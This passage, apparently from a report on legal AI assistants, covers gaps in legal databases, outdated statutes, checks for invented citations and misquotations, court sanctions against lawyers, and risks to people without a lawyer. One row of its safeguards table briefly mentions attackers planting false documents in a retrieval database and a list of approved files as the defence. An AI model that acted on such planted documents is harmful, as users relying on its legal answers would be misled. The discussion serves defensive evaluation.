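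The comparison may favour the vetted collection, because the same group of experts supplied both the documents and the reference answers. Many people on the forum are American, so a web search may also have returned American law. GPT-4 without any documents did better than GPT-3.5 with either source. The comparison suggests that a small collection is not necessarily a handicap, but it is not evidence that vetting makes the answers reliable.

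### A statement of coverage

An operator can also tell users what the database holds. A coverage statement should give, for each court or type of law, the first year covered, the date of the last update and any known gaps. A hypothetical statement might read "Administrative Court judgments from 2015 to 30 November 2026, excluding most judgments given orally". A lawyer who found nothing in that database would know to look elsewhere for an oral judgment.

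Canada comes close to having a complete, free database of court judgments. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) reports that CanLII, a free database run by a non-profit of the country's law societies, describes its coverage of court judgments as generally complete for cases decided after 2001. A Canadian tribunal has said that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". American courts cannot assume that checking is this simple, because no free US service is nearly as complete.

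An assistant could also use the statement before it searches. If someone asks about a parking by-law and the database has no municipal law, the assistant can report the gap instead of searching for the nearest match. No one seems to have tested how much this would improve answers. The statement is the operator's own claim, so someone still has to check it against a sample of law from outside the database.

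### Legislation that software can read

Two public standards make it easier to store statutes with their structure and dates. Akoma Ntoso is a file format for legislation and other legal documents that labels each article, paragraph and item, and can record events such as amendments. The European Legislation Identifier (ELI) gives a law a permanent identifier and standard descriptive data, including separate fields for the date it enters into force and the date it starts to apply. Some systems also give identifiers to individual articles.

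With this information, a program can request an article as it stood on a particular day. But de Martim points out that many RAG systems lose this ability when they convert the files into passages. The labels may still be stored, but the retriever doesn't use them when it ranks passages and assembles the model's input. Adopting a standard therefore protects users only if the search uses the labels.

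### Can similarity search be enough?

De Martim, who works at Brazil's Federal Senate, thinks the problem with legal RAG is deeper than poor tuning. A retriever looks for text that resembles the question, while a lawyer needs the text that was valid on a certain date because of a certain official act. The argument identifies three limits of retrieval, each with an example from the Brazilian Constitution:

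- **Structure:** Article 150 bars public authorities from taxing certain groups. One of its items lists only "religious entities and temples of any cult" and their charities. A retriever that returns this item alone leaves out the ban on taxes, which is in the text above it.
- **Time:** Article 6 lists social rights. Housing joined the list in 2000, so the right answer to whether it was there in 1999 is no. A retriever may well return the current list instead.
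- **Cause:** The wording of the presumption of innocence has not changed since 1988, but the Supreme Court has repeatedly changed its mind about whether prison can begin before a conviction is final. It allowed this in 1991, stopped it in 2009, allowed it again in 2016 and stopped it in 2019. A user needs to know which decision controls the answer.

The proposed remedy has four parts. The database stores legal units, such as articles and items, and attaches text to them. It records each amendment or binding ruling as an event with its own date and authority. It records when a rule applied separately from when the database held it. The language model can use only a fixed set of operations, such as "get this article as of this date". If the model wrote its own database queries, it could leave out the condition that excludes repealed versions, and the query would still run.

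For the housing question, such a system would work as follows:

1. The language model identifies the provision as Article 6 and the date as 1999.
2. The database finds the version that began with the Constitution of 5 October 1988 and ended with Amendment 26 of 14 February 2000.
3. It returns that text, together with the acts that began and ended it.
4. The model answers that the Constitution did not list housing in 1999 and that an amendment added it the following year.

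If no version of a law was in force on the relevant date, the database reports that. It can also report that a question is about a jurisdiction it does not cover, which helps distinguish missing law from a failed search.

Part of the argument amounts to a proof that a better similarity measure isn't enough if the retriever returns only the relevant constitutional clause. Suppose two users ask whether a man can go to prison once an appeals court has upheld his conviction, one for 2010 and the other for 2017. The correct answers are opposite, but the clause is the same, so the model receives identical law for both questions.

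Similarity to the clause therefore cannot be enough, but similarity search might still work, because the database may also include the rulings of 2009 and 2016, and a search might find them. An operator can also write dates into the passages, or filter by date before the search, as in the Munich test. The French tax system, which combined similarity search with stored dates, led models to the right article and figure 98.3% of the time.

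The argument establishes that similarity search offers no guarantee, but the paper has no experiment measuring how often it fails. The paper concludes only that similarity is insufficient "as the sole foundation" for high-stakes uses, and it accepts similarity search for exploratory research. Some of its criteria are stricter than a user might need. For example, a system fails the test if it lets a language model work out an old version of a law from the original and its amendments, even if the result is right.

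The remedy also depends on first finding the right provision. A tenant who describes a dispute with a landlord seldom names the provision, so the system has to match everyday words to it, often by similarity search. De Martim acknowledges that the model may choose the wrong operations and that experts would have to build and maintain the database at considerable cost. If an editor had entered a wrong date, the fixed operations would also return it every time.

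### Searching more thoroughly

When the law is in the database but the retriever misses it, the operator can make the search follow citations between provisions, add a summary to every passage, or have a model read most of a legal code, as STARA does.

Many newer assistants work as agents, which means they search, read the results and decide what to search for next. This helps when one provision refers to another, but it takes time and can make a model less likely to decline when the answer is missing.

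Liu and colleagues measured how much search tools help models with a related task, finding false citations in legal briefs. They took excerpts from US appeals briefs filed before 2022 and planted errors in half of them. They also used statements, many of them false, that earlier language models had written about cases. The test set had 390 items. Models either judged the citations from memory or worked as agents that could search CourtListener and the web, with up to 30 steps per excerpt.

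| Model | Errors found, memory | Errors found, agent | Alarms that were right, memory | Alarms that were right, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 58% | 84% | 37% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44% | 67% | 25% | 17% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32% | 65% | 46% | 29% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 31% | 55% | 15% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | not tested | 63% | not tested | 76% |

Search helped every model find more errors, but Gemini and Qwen also raised a larger share of false alarms. Claude Opus 4.8 ran in a different agent program, Claude Code, so its results reflect the program as well as the model. It missed more errors than GPT-5, but about three-quarters of its alarms were correct.

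The agents also wasted effort. GPT-5 used an average of 15 steps per excerpt and reached the limit on 30% of excerpts, often after repeating a search that had already failed. The median excerpt had only two citations, while a full brief can have hundreds.

### General assistants with legal databases

In 2026, large AI companies began to build legal products on their general assistants. Microsoft was the fourth to do so in five months when it launched Copilot for Legal on 15 October (Ambrogi, 2026, *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal*). OpenAI had released Astra for Law in September and announced 26 ChatGPT plugins from legal technology companies. It named only four of those companies, including Thomson Reuters (Ambrogi, 2026, *Yesterday Came OpenAI’s Launch Into Legal*).

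Several of the new connections are to CourtListener. Free Law Project offers a connector that gives an assistant access to CourtListener's court opinions, federal filings and network of citations between cases. It uses the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting assistants to outside tools. The connector became available in Google's Gemini Enterprise for Legal in August (Whiston, 2026, *The Power of CourtListener Now Integrates With Google Cloud's Gemini Enterprise*) and as a ChatGPT plugin in September (Dahlberg, 2026, *Grounded Legal Research in ChatGPT*). Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms, added more than nine million CourtListener opinions to its product in June. Microsoft 365 Copilot users can connect to a different research service, from Descrybe (2026).

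With a live connection to a legal database, an assistant doesn't have to rely on an old copy. But if several assistants use CourtListener, they share its gaps. A lawyer who asks two of them about a missing ruling may get the same wrong answer twice and take the agreement as confirmation.

No published test seems to compare these assistants' legal answers with and without their new connections. Searching the open web is not always enough. *Introducing BigLaw Bench* (Toulme, 2026) describes a set of case-law problems that leading models could not solve in March even with web search. Harvey chose the problems because the models failed on them, so they do not show how often such failures happen.

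### Does the case exist?

A citation check can catch an invented case after the assistant has written its answer. Free Law Project's Citation Lookup is free and takes one citation at a time. The project's programming interface, launched in 2024, lets developers check a whole document. Both show whether CourtListener has a matching case. As Hicks explains, they do not check whether the case supports the point, so the reader has to open the case to find out.

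How much a failed lookup means depends on coverage. Let *f* be the share of citations that are invented and *c* the share of real cited cases that the database holds. If the lookup finds every real case in the database and never matches an invented one, the probability that an unmatched citation is invented is

*f* / [*f* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *c*)]

Suppose that 5% of citations are invented, and a checker flags any citation it cannot find in its database. If the database covers 99% of real citations, about 84% of flagged citations are invented. If it covers 90%, only about 34% are invented, so most flagged citations are real. A coverage statement would help a lawyer judge which situation applies.

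The test by Liu and colleagues included 132 genuine citations that CourtListener's lookup could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 66% of them and GPT-5 flagged 25%. GPT-5 confirmed 40 of the citations it did not flag through further searches, such as web searches. A good checker should therefore report "not found in this database" and keep looking before it calls a case fake.

### Does the quotation match?

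A real case may not contain the words attributed to it. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) describes a court filing that accurately cited *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, a 2003 decision by a federal court in New York, but quoted a sentence about a lawyer's "nondelegable" duty that does not appear in the opinion.

Ordinary software can check a quotation against the stored opinion word by word, without a language model. But the stored text must be clean, because an extraction error such as "o+cer" for "officer" would make an accurate quotation look false. In the study by Liu and colleagues, 20% of the opinions that the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. GPT-5 found 95% of the planted misquotations, even though they replaced only one or two words with synonyms. It found just 53% of the wrong page references, partly because many official page numbers are available only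 on Westlaw and Lexis.

### Does the source support the claim?

The next check tests whether the source supports what the answer says about it. *HalluGraph* is one method for doing this. Noël, Sedou and colleagues (2025), in *HalluGraph*, turn the retrieved text, the question and the answer into three knowledge graphs. Each graph has entities, such as people, dates and provisions, and relations between them, such as "tenant pays landlord". The program then calculates two shares:

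EG = answer entities that also appear in the text or question / all answer entities

RP = answer relations that also appear in the text or question / all answer relations

The final score combines them, with a weight *α* of about 0.7:

score = *α* × EG + (1 − *α*) × RP

Suppose a lease requires the tenant to pay the landlord €2,000, but the answer says the landlord must pay the tenant. All the entities are in the lease, so EG is 1, but the only relation is wrong, so RP is 0 and the score is 0.7. If the answer also has nine correct relations, RP rises to 0.9 and the score to 0.97. One serious mistake can therefore barely lower the score of a long answer, and the user may miss it unless the system also shows which relation failed. *HalluGraph* can do this, which may be more useful than the score.

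Noël and colleagues tested the method on 550 questions about commercial leases and 550 about appeals court opinions. They made false answers by swapping names or adding contradictions. The method scored faithful answers above altered ones about 94% of the time for leases and 84% for opinions, where guessing would give 50%. An existing program that tests whether one text implies another reached 92% and 69%, so the new method had a clear advantage only on the opinions.

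The test favors EG because a swapped name is exactly the kind of error it detects, while real errors are often less obvious. The program also needs a language model to extract the relations, which adds cost, and it sometimes misses entities in complicated clauses.

Verma ran a harder test by altering real citations, either replacing the cited case with an unrelated one or changing only the page. The models read the paragraph containing the citation and the text that the altered citation pointed to, then judged whether that text supported the claim. They caught 93 to 100% of the errors when the case was unrelated. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37 to 61% in court opinions and 52 to 83% in briefs, apparently because a page on the same subject often looked like support.

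High reasoning effort helped, but GPT-5.4 still missed 40% of the wrong page citations in court opinions and 18% in briefs. An instruction to check that the cited page supported the claim improved detection but increased false alarms. Some of the missed errors may not have been real errors, because three legal analysts who checked a small sample agreed with the intended labels 84 to 88% of the time.

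False alarms could be a serious burden. On briefs, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 83% of the wrong pages and wrongly flagged 12% of the valid citations. If 50 of 1,000 citations had a wrong page, it would catch about 41 of them and flag 113 valid ones. A lawyer would have to check all 154 flagged citations to find the 41 with wrong pages.

### One answer through every check

These checks can miss an outdated statute, as in the example of the German tenant's email. The tenant objects by email to the end of a lease on 20 February 2025. The assistant retrieves the version of section 574b of the Civil Code that expired on 31 December 2024. It accurately quotes the old text, which requires a written objection, and so answers that the email is invalid.

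| Check | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | "Section 574b of the Civil Code" with the list of provisions | Passes, because the section exists |
| Quotation | The quoted words with the stored passage | Passes, because the words are identical |
| Support | The claim about written form with the stored passage | Passes, because the old text required it |
| Version | 20 February 2025 with the dates when the passage applied | Fails, because the passage had expired |

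*HalluGraph* would probably give this answer a perfect score, because the section, the tenant, the objection and the requirement of written form all appear in the passage. Even if the answer mentioned 20 February 2025, its entity grounding (EG) score would not fall, since the method also accepts entities from the user's question.

A quotation check against the current official text would have exposed the problem, since the wording has changed. But it would also raise a false alarm for a tenant who objected in 2024, when the old text applied. The version check works for both tenants if the database has the right dates and the system has the date of the tenant's objection. If either date is missing, the check should report that it could not run.

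For court decisions, a citator replaces the version check. CourtListener does not yet have one, so an assistant that relies on CourtListener alone could use an overruled case and still pass the first three checks.

The version check can't detect errors in the stored text of the current version. If a scanning error had changed a deadline in the current section 574b from two months to three, an answer that repeated the error would pass all four checks. To catch the error, the assistant or the user would have to compare the stored text with the official publication.

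### Matching safeguards to failures

The figures below come from different tests, so they do not rank the safeguards against one another.

| Failure | Safeguard | Evidence | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The law is missing from the database | Coverage statement | No test of its effect on answers | Someone has to measure the gaps and keep the statement current. |
| The retrieved passages do not contain the answer | Instruction to decline, or a separate sufficiency check | Unsupported claims fell from 71% to zero in one small test, but instructions worked poorly in others. | The system also refuses questions it could answer. |
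| The retriever misses a provision | Citation links, or a model that reads most of the code | Links added one to four points. STARA reached 83% accuracy, against 58% and 64% for two commercial tools. | STARA needed days for a survey of all the states. |
| The retriever picks the wrong contract | A summary added to every passage | Results from the wrong document fell by about half, to 19%. | A model has to summarise each document. |
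| The statute is the wrong version | Stored versions and a date filter | ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome 83% of the time, against 47% with web search. | The operator needs every version with its dates, and the system needs the right as-of date. |
| A later court has overruled the case | Citator | Shepard's and KeyCite missed or mislabelled about a third of negative treatments in a 2018 study. | The main services require a subscription. |
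| Someone has planted a false document | List of approved files | Successful attacks fell from 16% to 2%. | False claims can still enter through unchecked summaries. |
| The official copy has an error | Comparison with the authoritative publication | No measured error rate | The authoritative text may be hard to obtain or contain the same error. |
| The cited case is invented | Citation lookup | Four of the five models that Liu and colleagues ran in their own agent program found over 80% of invented cases. | Real cases missing from the database cause false alarms. |
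| The quotation is wrong | Word-by-word comparison | GPT-5 found 95% of altered quotations. | The stored text has to be clean. |
| The source does not support the claim | Support check | Models caught 37 to 83% of wrong pages in the tests by Verma. | They wrongly flagged between 4% and 52% of valid citations. |

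## Who may rely on the answer, and who answers for its errors?

Suppose a lawyer and a tenant each ask an assistant about the emailed objection from the last section, and both get the outdated answer that the objection is invalid. The lawyer can open section 574b on the German government's website and see that the current version allows objections by email. The tenant sees a real section number and a precise quotation, has no particular reason to doubt either, and may start looking for another flat.

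Courts and professional bodies require lawyers to check the assistant's answers, and can punish those who do not. Nobody has to check an answer given to a tenant, although the organisation that runs the assistant may have to pay if that answer is wrong.

### What lawyers have to check

The American Bar Association's guidance on AI, Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024, is influential but not binding law. It lets the amount of checking vary with the tool and the task. A tool made for legal work may need less checking, particularly if the lawyer has used it before and has good reason to trust it.

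The leading English ruling on legal research with AI is the High Court's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), which dealt with two cases in which the court knew or suspected that lawyers had filed false material from AI tools. The court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources before they advise a client or address a court. Lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research have the same duty.

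The check can be as simple as reading the Act. In one of the two cases, the claimant's barrister wrote that section 188(3) of the Housing Act 1996 "requires" a council to house a homeless person while it reviews its decision, but under the section the council "may" do so.

The High Court listed four kinds of authoritative source: the government's database of legislation, the National Archives' database of judgments, the official Law Reports, and the databases of reputable legal publishers. All of these can have defects. On the government's legislation site, some statutes carry a notice that its editors have not yet applied recent amendments.

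A lawyer who compares an assistant's answer with a reputable publisher's text seems to have done what the court asked, even if that text is wrong. But if the assistant searches the same publisher's database, the lawyer is checking the answer against its own source, which cannot reveal an error in that source.

In England, the penalties depend mostly on what the lawyer knew. A lawyer who carelessly files a false citation can be publicly reprimanded, ordered to pay the other side's wasted costs, and referred to the regulator. The High Court considers a reprimand alone too mild in all but exceptional cases. A lawyer is in contempt of court, which carries up to two years in prison, only if they knew the material was false or did not honestly believe it was true.

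On 2 July 2026, India's Supreme Court went further in *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd. and Another* (2026), a case about a company that had guaranteed another company's bank loans. A tribunal had opened insolvency proceedings against the guarantor and cited six judgments in support. Three of the citations led to no judgment, one belonged to a different case, and two were accurate but came with paragraphs that do not appear in the judgments. The bank said that its lawyers had cited none of them and that the tribunal had found them through its own research. An appeal tribunal repeated the list without noticing the errors.

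The judges declared it misconduct for an advocate to cite AI-generated precedents without verifying them, and told the Bar Council of India to draw up rules and penalties. They also held that a decision relying on invented precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law", even if the precedents did not affect the result. They set aside both rulings, so an application from 2023 had to start again.

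That rule is very strict about invented law but does not mention real law that is out of date. A tribunal that applied a repealed section would presumably be making an ordinary legal error, which the losing side would have to find and appeal.

American courts have mostly relied on existing rules. The Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, said it decided against a special rule on generative AI because its existing powers to discipline lawyers were enough. Some judges now also expect lawyers to check the other side's citations. The ABA Journal reports that in 2025 a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for invented citations and quotations but refused to award the opposing lawyers their fees, partly because they had not alerted the court to the problem.

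### When the tool comes from a trusted publisher

In April 2026, an American appeals court traced false statements of law in a brief to CoCounsel, the assistant that Thomson Reuters, one of the two big legal publishers, offers with Westlaw. The case, the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), was a prisoner's appeal against a drug sentence. A member of the defence lawyer's staff had uploaded trial court documents to CoCounsel to produce a first draft of the brief. The lawyer worked on the draft for six hours and then filed it. The judges became suspicious because the file name was still "CoCounsel Skill Results".

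The brief cited real authorities, but three of its quotations did not appear in any of them. It also stated that the Sixth Circuit had reversed an increase in a defendant's sentence in *United States v. Washington*, but the court had upheld the increase. Someone who checked only whether the cases existed would have found no errors.

The errors probably didn't come from missing law, since Westlaw presumably holds the Sixth Circuit's published decisions. The judges did not establish whether CoCounsel had retrieved the opinions and misread them or had never retrieved them. They ordered the lawyer to supply copies of every cited authority from Westlaw or LexisNexis, so they evidently trusted those databases more than CoCounsel's account of what they contain.

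The Sixth Circuit held that lawyers must verify what they file, whatever tool they use, and cited the study by Magesh and colleagues as a reason to be cautious with products from trusted providers. It refused to pay the lawyer for his work on the appeal, removed him from the case and referred him for possible discipline. His client was also harmed, because the appeal had to wait while a new lawyer wrote new briefs.

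Lawyers can also be mistaken about which database they are using. In a Los Angeles lawsuit over a fire-damaged house, a lawyer for the insurer State Farm admitted in 2026 that eight filings contained seven citations to cases that do not exist. According to CalMatters' *State Farm defense lawyers admit AI generated fake cases in LA lawsuit*, she had used an AI tool called Irys, wrongly believing that it was tied to her firm's Westlaw subscription and checked citations internally. The homeowner's lawyers found the errors. The lead defence lawyer, who said he had not known about the AI, accepted responsibility for the filings.

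However good Westlaw's collection was, it could not protect a lawyer whose tool had no connection to it. Wrongly assuming that a tool uses Westlaw may be a fairly common mistake. The NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a lawsuit over an alleged house collapse in which a supervising lawyer, whose junior had used AI for a brief, believed that the firm had recently obtained an AI-enhanced version of Westlaw. A label showing which collection, if any, an assistant had searched would make this mistake harder to make.

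A firm's own tool can cause the same trouble. The Supreme Court of India describes an English case from 2026 in which an internal AI program at the law firm Pinsent Masons produced a fake quotation from a statute. A junior lawyer did not check it and the supervising partners missed it. When the judge asked about the quotation, the firm sent a misleading explanation, also generated by the software. The judge found no deliberate dishonesty and did not start contempt proceedings, but the clients had to move to another firm.

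### What the count of court cases measures

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps the best-known list of decisions about AI-invented material. It had about 712 entries at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,184 by 10 October 2026, of which 1,492 were American (Vaquill, 2026). Hicks notes that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, but most involve people representing themselves. A separate British list reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October, according to Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026).

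Most of the cases in these counts provide no evidence about legal databases, though the counts are sometimes taken as evidence about legal research products. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that the people who filed the false material had most often used chatbots. Even a senior prosecutor's invented precedent in England apparently came from an AI answer in an internet search, according to a Guardian report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026).

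The list also favours errors that are easy to prove. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* generally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, usually a fake citation. A judge can detect a fake case by searching for it and finding nothing. If a brief accurately quotes a repealed statute, the judge may correct the mistake without asking where it came from, and the case will not appear on the list. Hicks mentions tests in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside, an error that can look like ordinary legal writing.

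The total also cannot give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants have prepared with AI. The number of entries tripled in less than a year, but some of that growth may have come from judges and opponents checking filings more closely.

### What the vendors promise

LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) collects several ambitious advertising claims for legal assistants. In 2023 Casetext, which created CoCounsel and which Thomson Reuters bought that year, claimed that its assistant "does not make up facts" because it would answer from reliable sources or not at all. The product in *Farris* was a later version of that assistant. LexisNexis promised hallucination-free linked citations but later added that it did not promise "perfection".

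Vendors promise much less in their contracts than in their advertising. LexisNexis's general terms have long provided its online services "as is" and excluded liability for errors or omissions in the materials. A subscriber on such terms has no guarantee that the database is accurate or complete. Customers with enough bargaining power may negotiate better terms.

A lawyer who loses a case because of a missing precedent may have to compensate the client without being able to recover the money from the publisher. No published ruling seems to have made a legal publisher pay for a wrong answer from its AI assistant. Courts have so far dealt with the lawyers who filed the answers.

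Publishers warn users about some defects. When a decision discusses invented citations, Westlaw adds an editor's note near the top within a day or two, according to the UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The note says that the citations are unverified and probably came from an AI tool used by a party or its lawyer, and Westlaw leaves them without links. A person who opens the decision will see the note, but an AI assistant may receive a passage without it.

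### Does checking use up the time saved?

If a lawyer has to check everything, an assistant may save little time. Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that as AI makes legal work more efficient, the need to check its output by hand grows to match, so its net value to lawyers will often be negligible. The calculation is a subtraction:

net value = time and money saved − cost of checking

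The argument starts from the premise that language models have no built-in connection to the facts and that users cannot see how the models reach an answer. Lawyers owe a strict duty of honesty to the court, so they have to make up for both problems by checking the answers. More important work needs more checking, so using a model saves less on the work where savings would be most valuable.

In an example from Above the Law's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii*, an assistant produces research that would have taken a lawyer ten hours, with 25 citations. The lawyer then has to confirm that each case exists and supports the point, which by the article's estimate could easily take eight hours, or about 19 minutes per citation. Checking would use up all ten hours saved at 24 minutes per citation, but only about two at five minutes.

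The result therefore depends on a number that Yuvaraj (2025) did not measure, and *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* calls the argument a hypothesis. A critic in Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) objects that no evidence shows checking cases from AI takes longer than checking cases found in other ways. Lawyers already have to check their juniors' work, and editing a decent draft is faster than starting from nothing. The critic also thinks it is unfair to judge legal AI by general chatbots, which are the wrong tools for research.

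The effort of checking also varies with the task. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) describes it as light for low-stakes work and heavy for core legal work. A lawyer who asks for a summary of a familiar contract may spot a mistake immediately, while a list of every state's rules on a subject could take days to confirm.

A reader who replied to the Slaw article pointed out that checking the 25 cases in an answer won't reveal a 26th that the assistant left out. To find it, the lawyer has to search again, preferably in a different collection. In the ten-hour example, suppose that each citation takes 15 minutes to check, or six and a quarter hours in total, and that the second search takes another three hours. The assistant then saves only 45 minutes. If the lawyer had good evidence that the database was complete and the search seldom missed anything, a much shorter second search might be enough,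 and the assistant would save several hours.

Whether lawyers check the answers depends partly on what happens if they don't. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers keep checking because the sanctions for skipping the check are worse than the work of doing it. The hundreds of lawyers on Charlotin's list show that the threat of sanctions does not always work. It also gives lawyers less reason to check for outdated or missing law, because a judge is less likely to notice or punish those errors.

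*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) points to a similar gap in a survey of 380 Indian law students. Students who had come across fabricated citations reported checking AI answers more often. The experience may have made them careful, or careful students may find more fabrications. Someone who starts checking only after seeing a fake case may never get such a warning about a statute that has changed.

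### People without a lawyer

People without legal training have fewer ways to check an answer, and many don't seem to try. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) examined 153 reports on Reddit of people using AI for legal problems, and 5,341 reactions from other users. A minority compared answers from several models, and some asked an online community before acting. Most reports mentioned no checking, and their writers acted on advice that was reassuring and sounded like a lawyer's.

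Some of these people may have checked without writing about it, and Reddit users are not typical of everyone with a legal problem. But comparing several models' answers is weak protection against database errors, because the models may have the same gap.

New York City's MyCity chatbot shows that an official source does not solve this problem. The city launched it in October 2023 to answer business owners' questions using the city's web pages. In March 2024 the news site The Markup found that it told employers they could take a share of workers' tips and told landlords they could refuse tenants with housing vouchers. Both are illegal in the city. The city kept the chatbot running with stronger warnings. In January 2026 a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, announced he would shut it down.

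The published answers do not show whether the city's pages lacked the relevant rules, the search missed them or the model did not use them. The cause hardly matters to a shop owner, who would still owe workers any tips taken on the chatbot's advice. American courts rarely excuse people for breaking the law because an official source misinformed them.

A private company may have to pay for its chatbot's mistakes. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It replied that he could apply for the reduction after buying his ticket. The reply linked to another page of the airline's website, which stated the opposite. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's argument that it was not responsible for what the chatbot told him, and awarded him about C$650 in damages plus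 interest and fees.

The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not. That reasoning would help a user whose assistant misstated a law while linking to the right text. But the decision does not bind other courts, and the case was about the airline's own fares, whereas a legal assistant describes rules made by others. The assistant's operator also usually tells users not to treat its answers as legal advice. The conversation took place in November 2022, so the chatbot was probably older and simpler than today's assistants.

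### Assistants built for the public

Courts and legal-aid groups have tried to do better with small, carefully chosen knowledge bases. NBC News reported in January 2026 that Alaska's court system had spent more than a year on an assistant for people dealing with a relative's estate, although the developers had expected it to take a few months. They had told the assistant to use only the court's materials, but when testers asked where to find legal help, it suggested the alumni network of an Alaska law school, even though the state has no law school.

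An Indian research prototype, described in *Falkor-IRAC* (2026), has a database that links 51 important judgments to the points they decided. A checking program rejects any answer whose citations it cannot trace through those links. The paper argues that a legal-aid worker is better off being told "cannot verify" than being given an invented answer that sounds certain. But with only 51 judgments, the system offers little help with many everyday problems. A person in custody would need an answer about bail urgently, yet the system ran out of time on all four bail questions in the test, partly because the database had so little on the subject.

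An English firm, Garfield Law, narrows the task instead. In 2025 the solicitors' regulator authorised it as the country's first law firm to provide its services through AI, and it has since won a court order for an unpaid fee. The Supreme Court of India notes that the regulator was reassured that the system cannot propose case law, where language models are most likely to invent things. The system takes a step only with the client's approval. Named solicitors are responsible for everything it produces, and the firm must carry insurance, so clients don't have to work out who will compensate them for a mistake.

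### Compared with no advice

Many people who ask an assistant for help would otherwise get no advice. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, found in 2022 that low-income Americans got no help or not enough for 92% of their serious civil legal problems. Their alternative is often guessing, so an assistant too unreliable for a court filing may still be an improvement.

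Suppose that acting on a correct answer would gain a tenant €1,000 and acting on a wrong one would lose €500, compared with doing nothing. If *p* is the chance that the answer is right, following it is worthwhile on average when

1,000*p* > 500(1 − *p*)

which is true whenever *p* is above one-third. If a wrong answer would cost the tenant a home worth €9,000 to replace, *p* has to be above 90%. The same assistant could therefore be worth using to ask for a deposit back and too risky for deciding whether to ignore an eviction notice.

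The tenant, however, does not know *p* and cannot easily estimate it. The operator can estimate it much more easily by testing the assistant on real questions, and can publish the results for each area of law. The operator can also have the assistant send people to a legal-aid office or a court help desk when the stakes are high, if there is one with time to see them.
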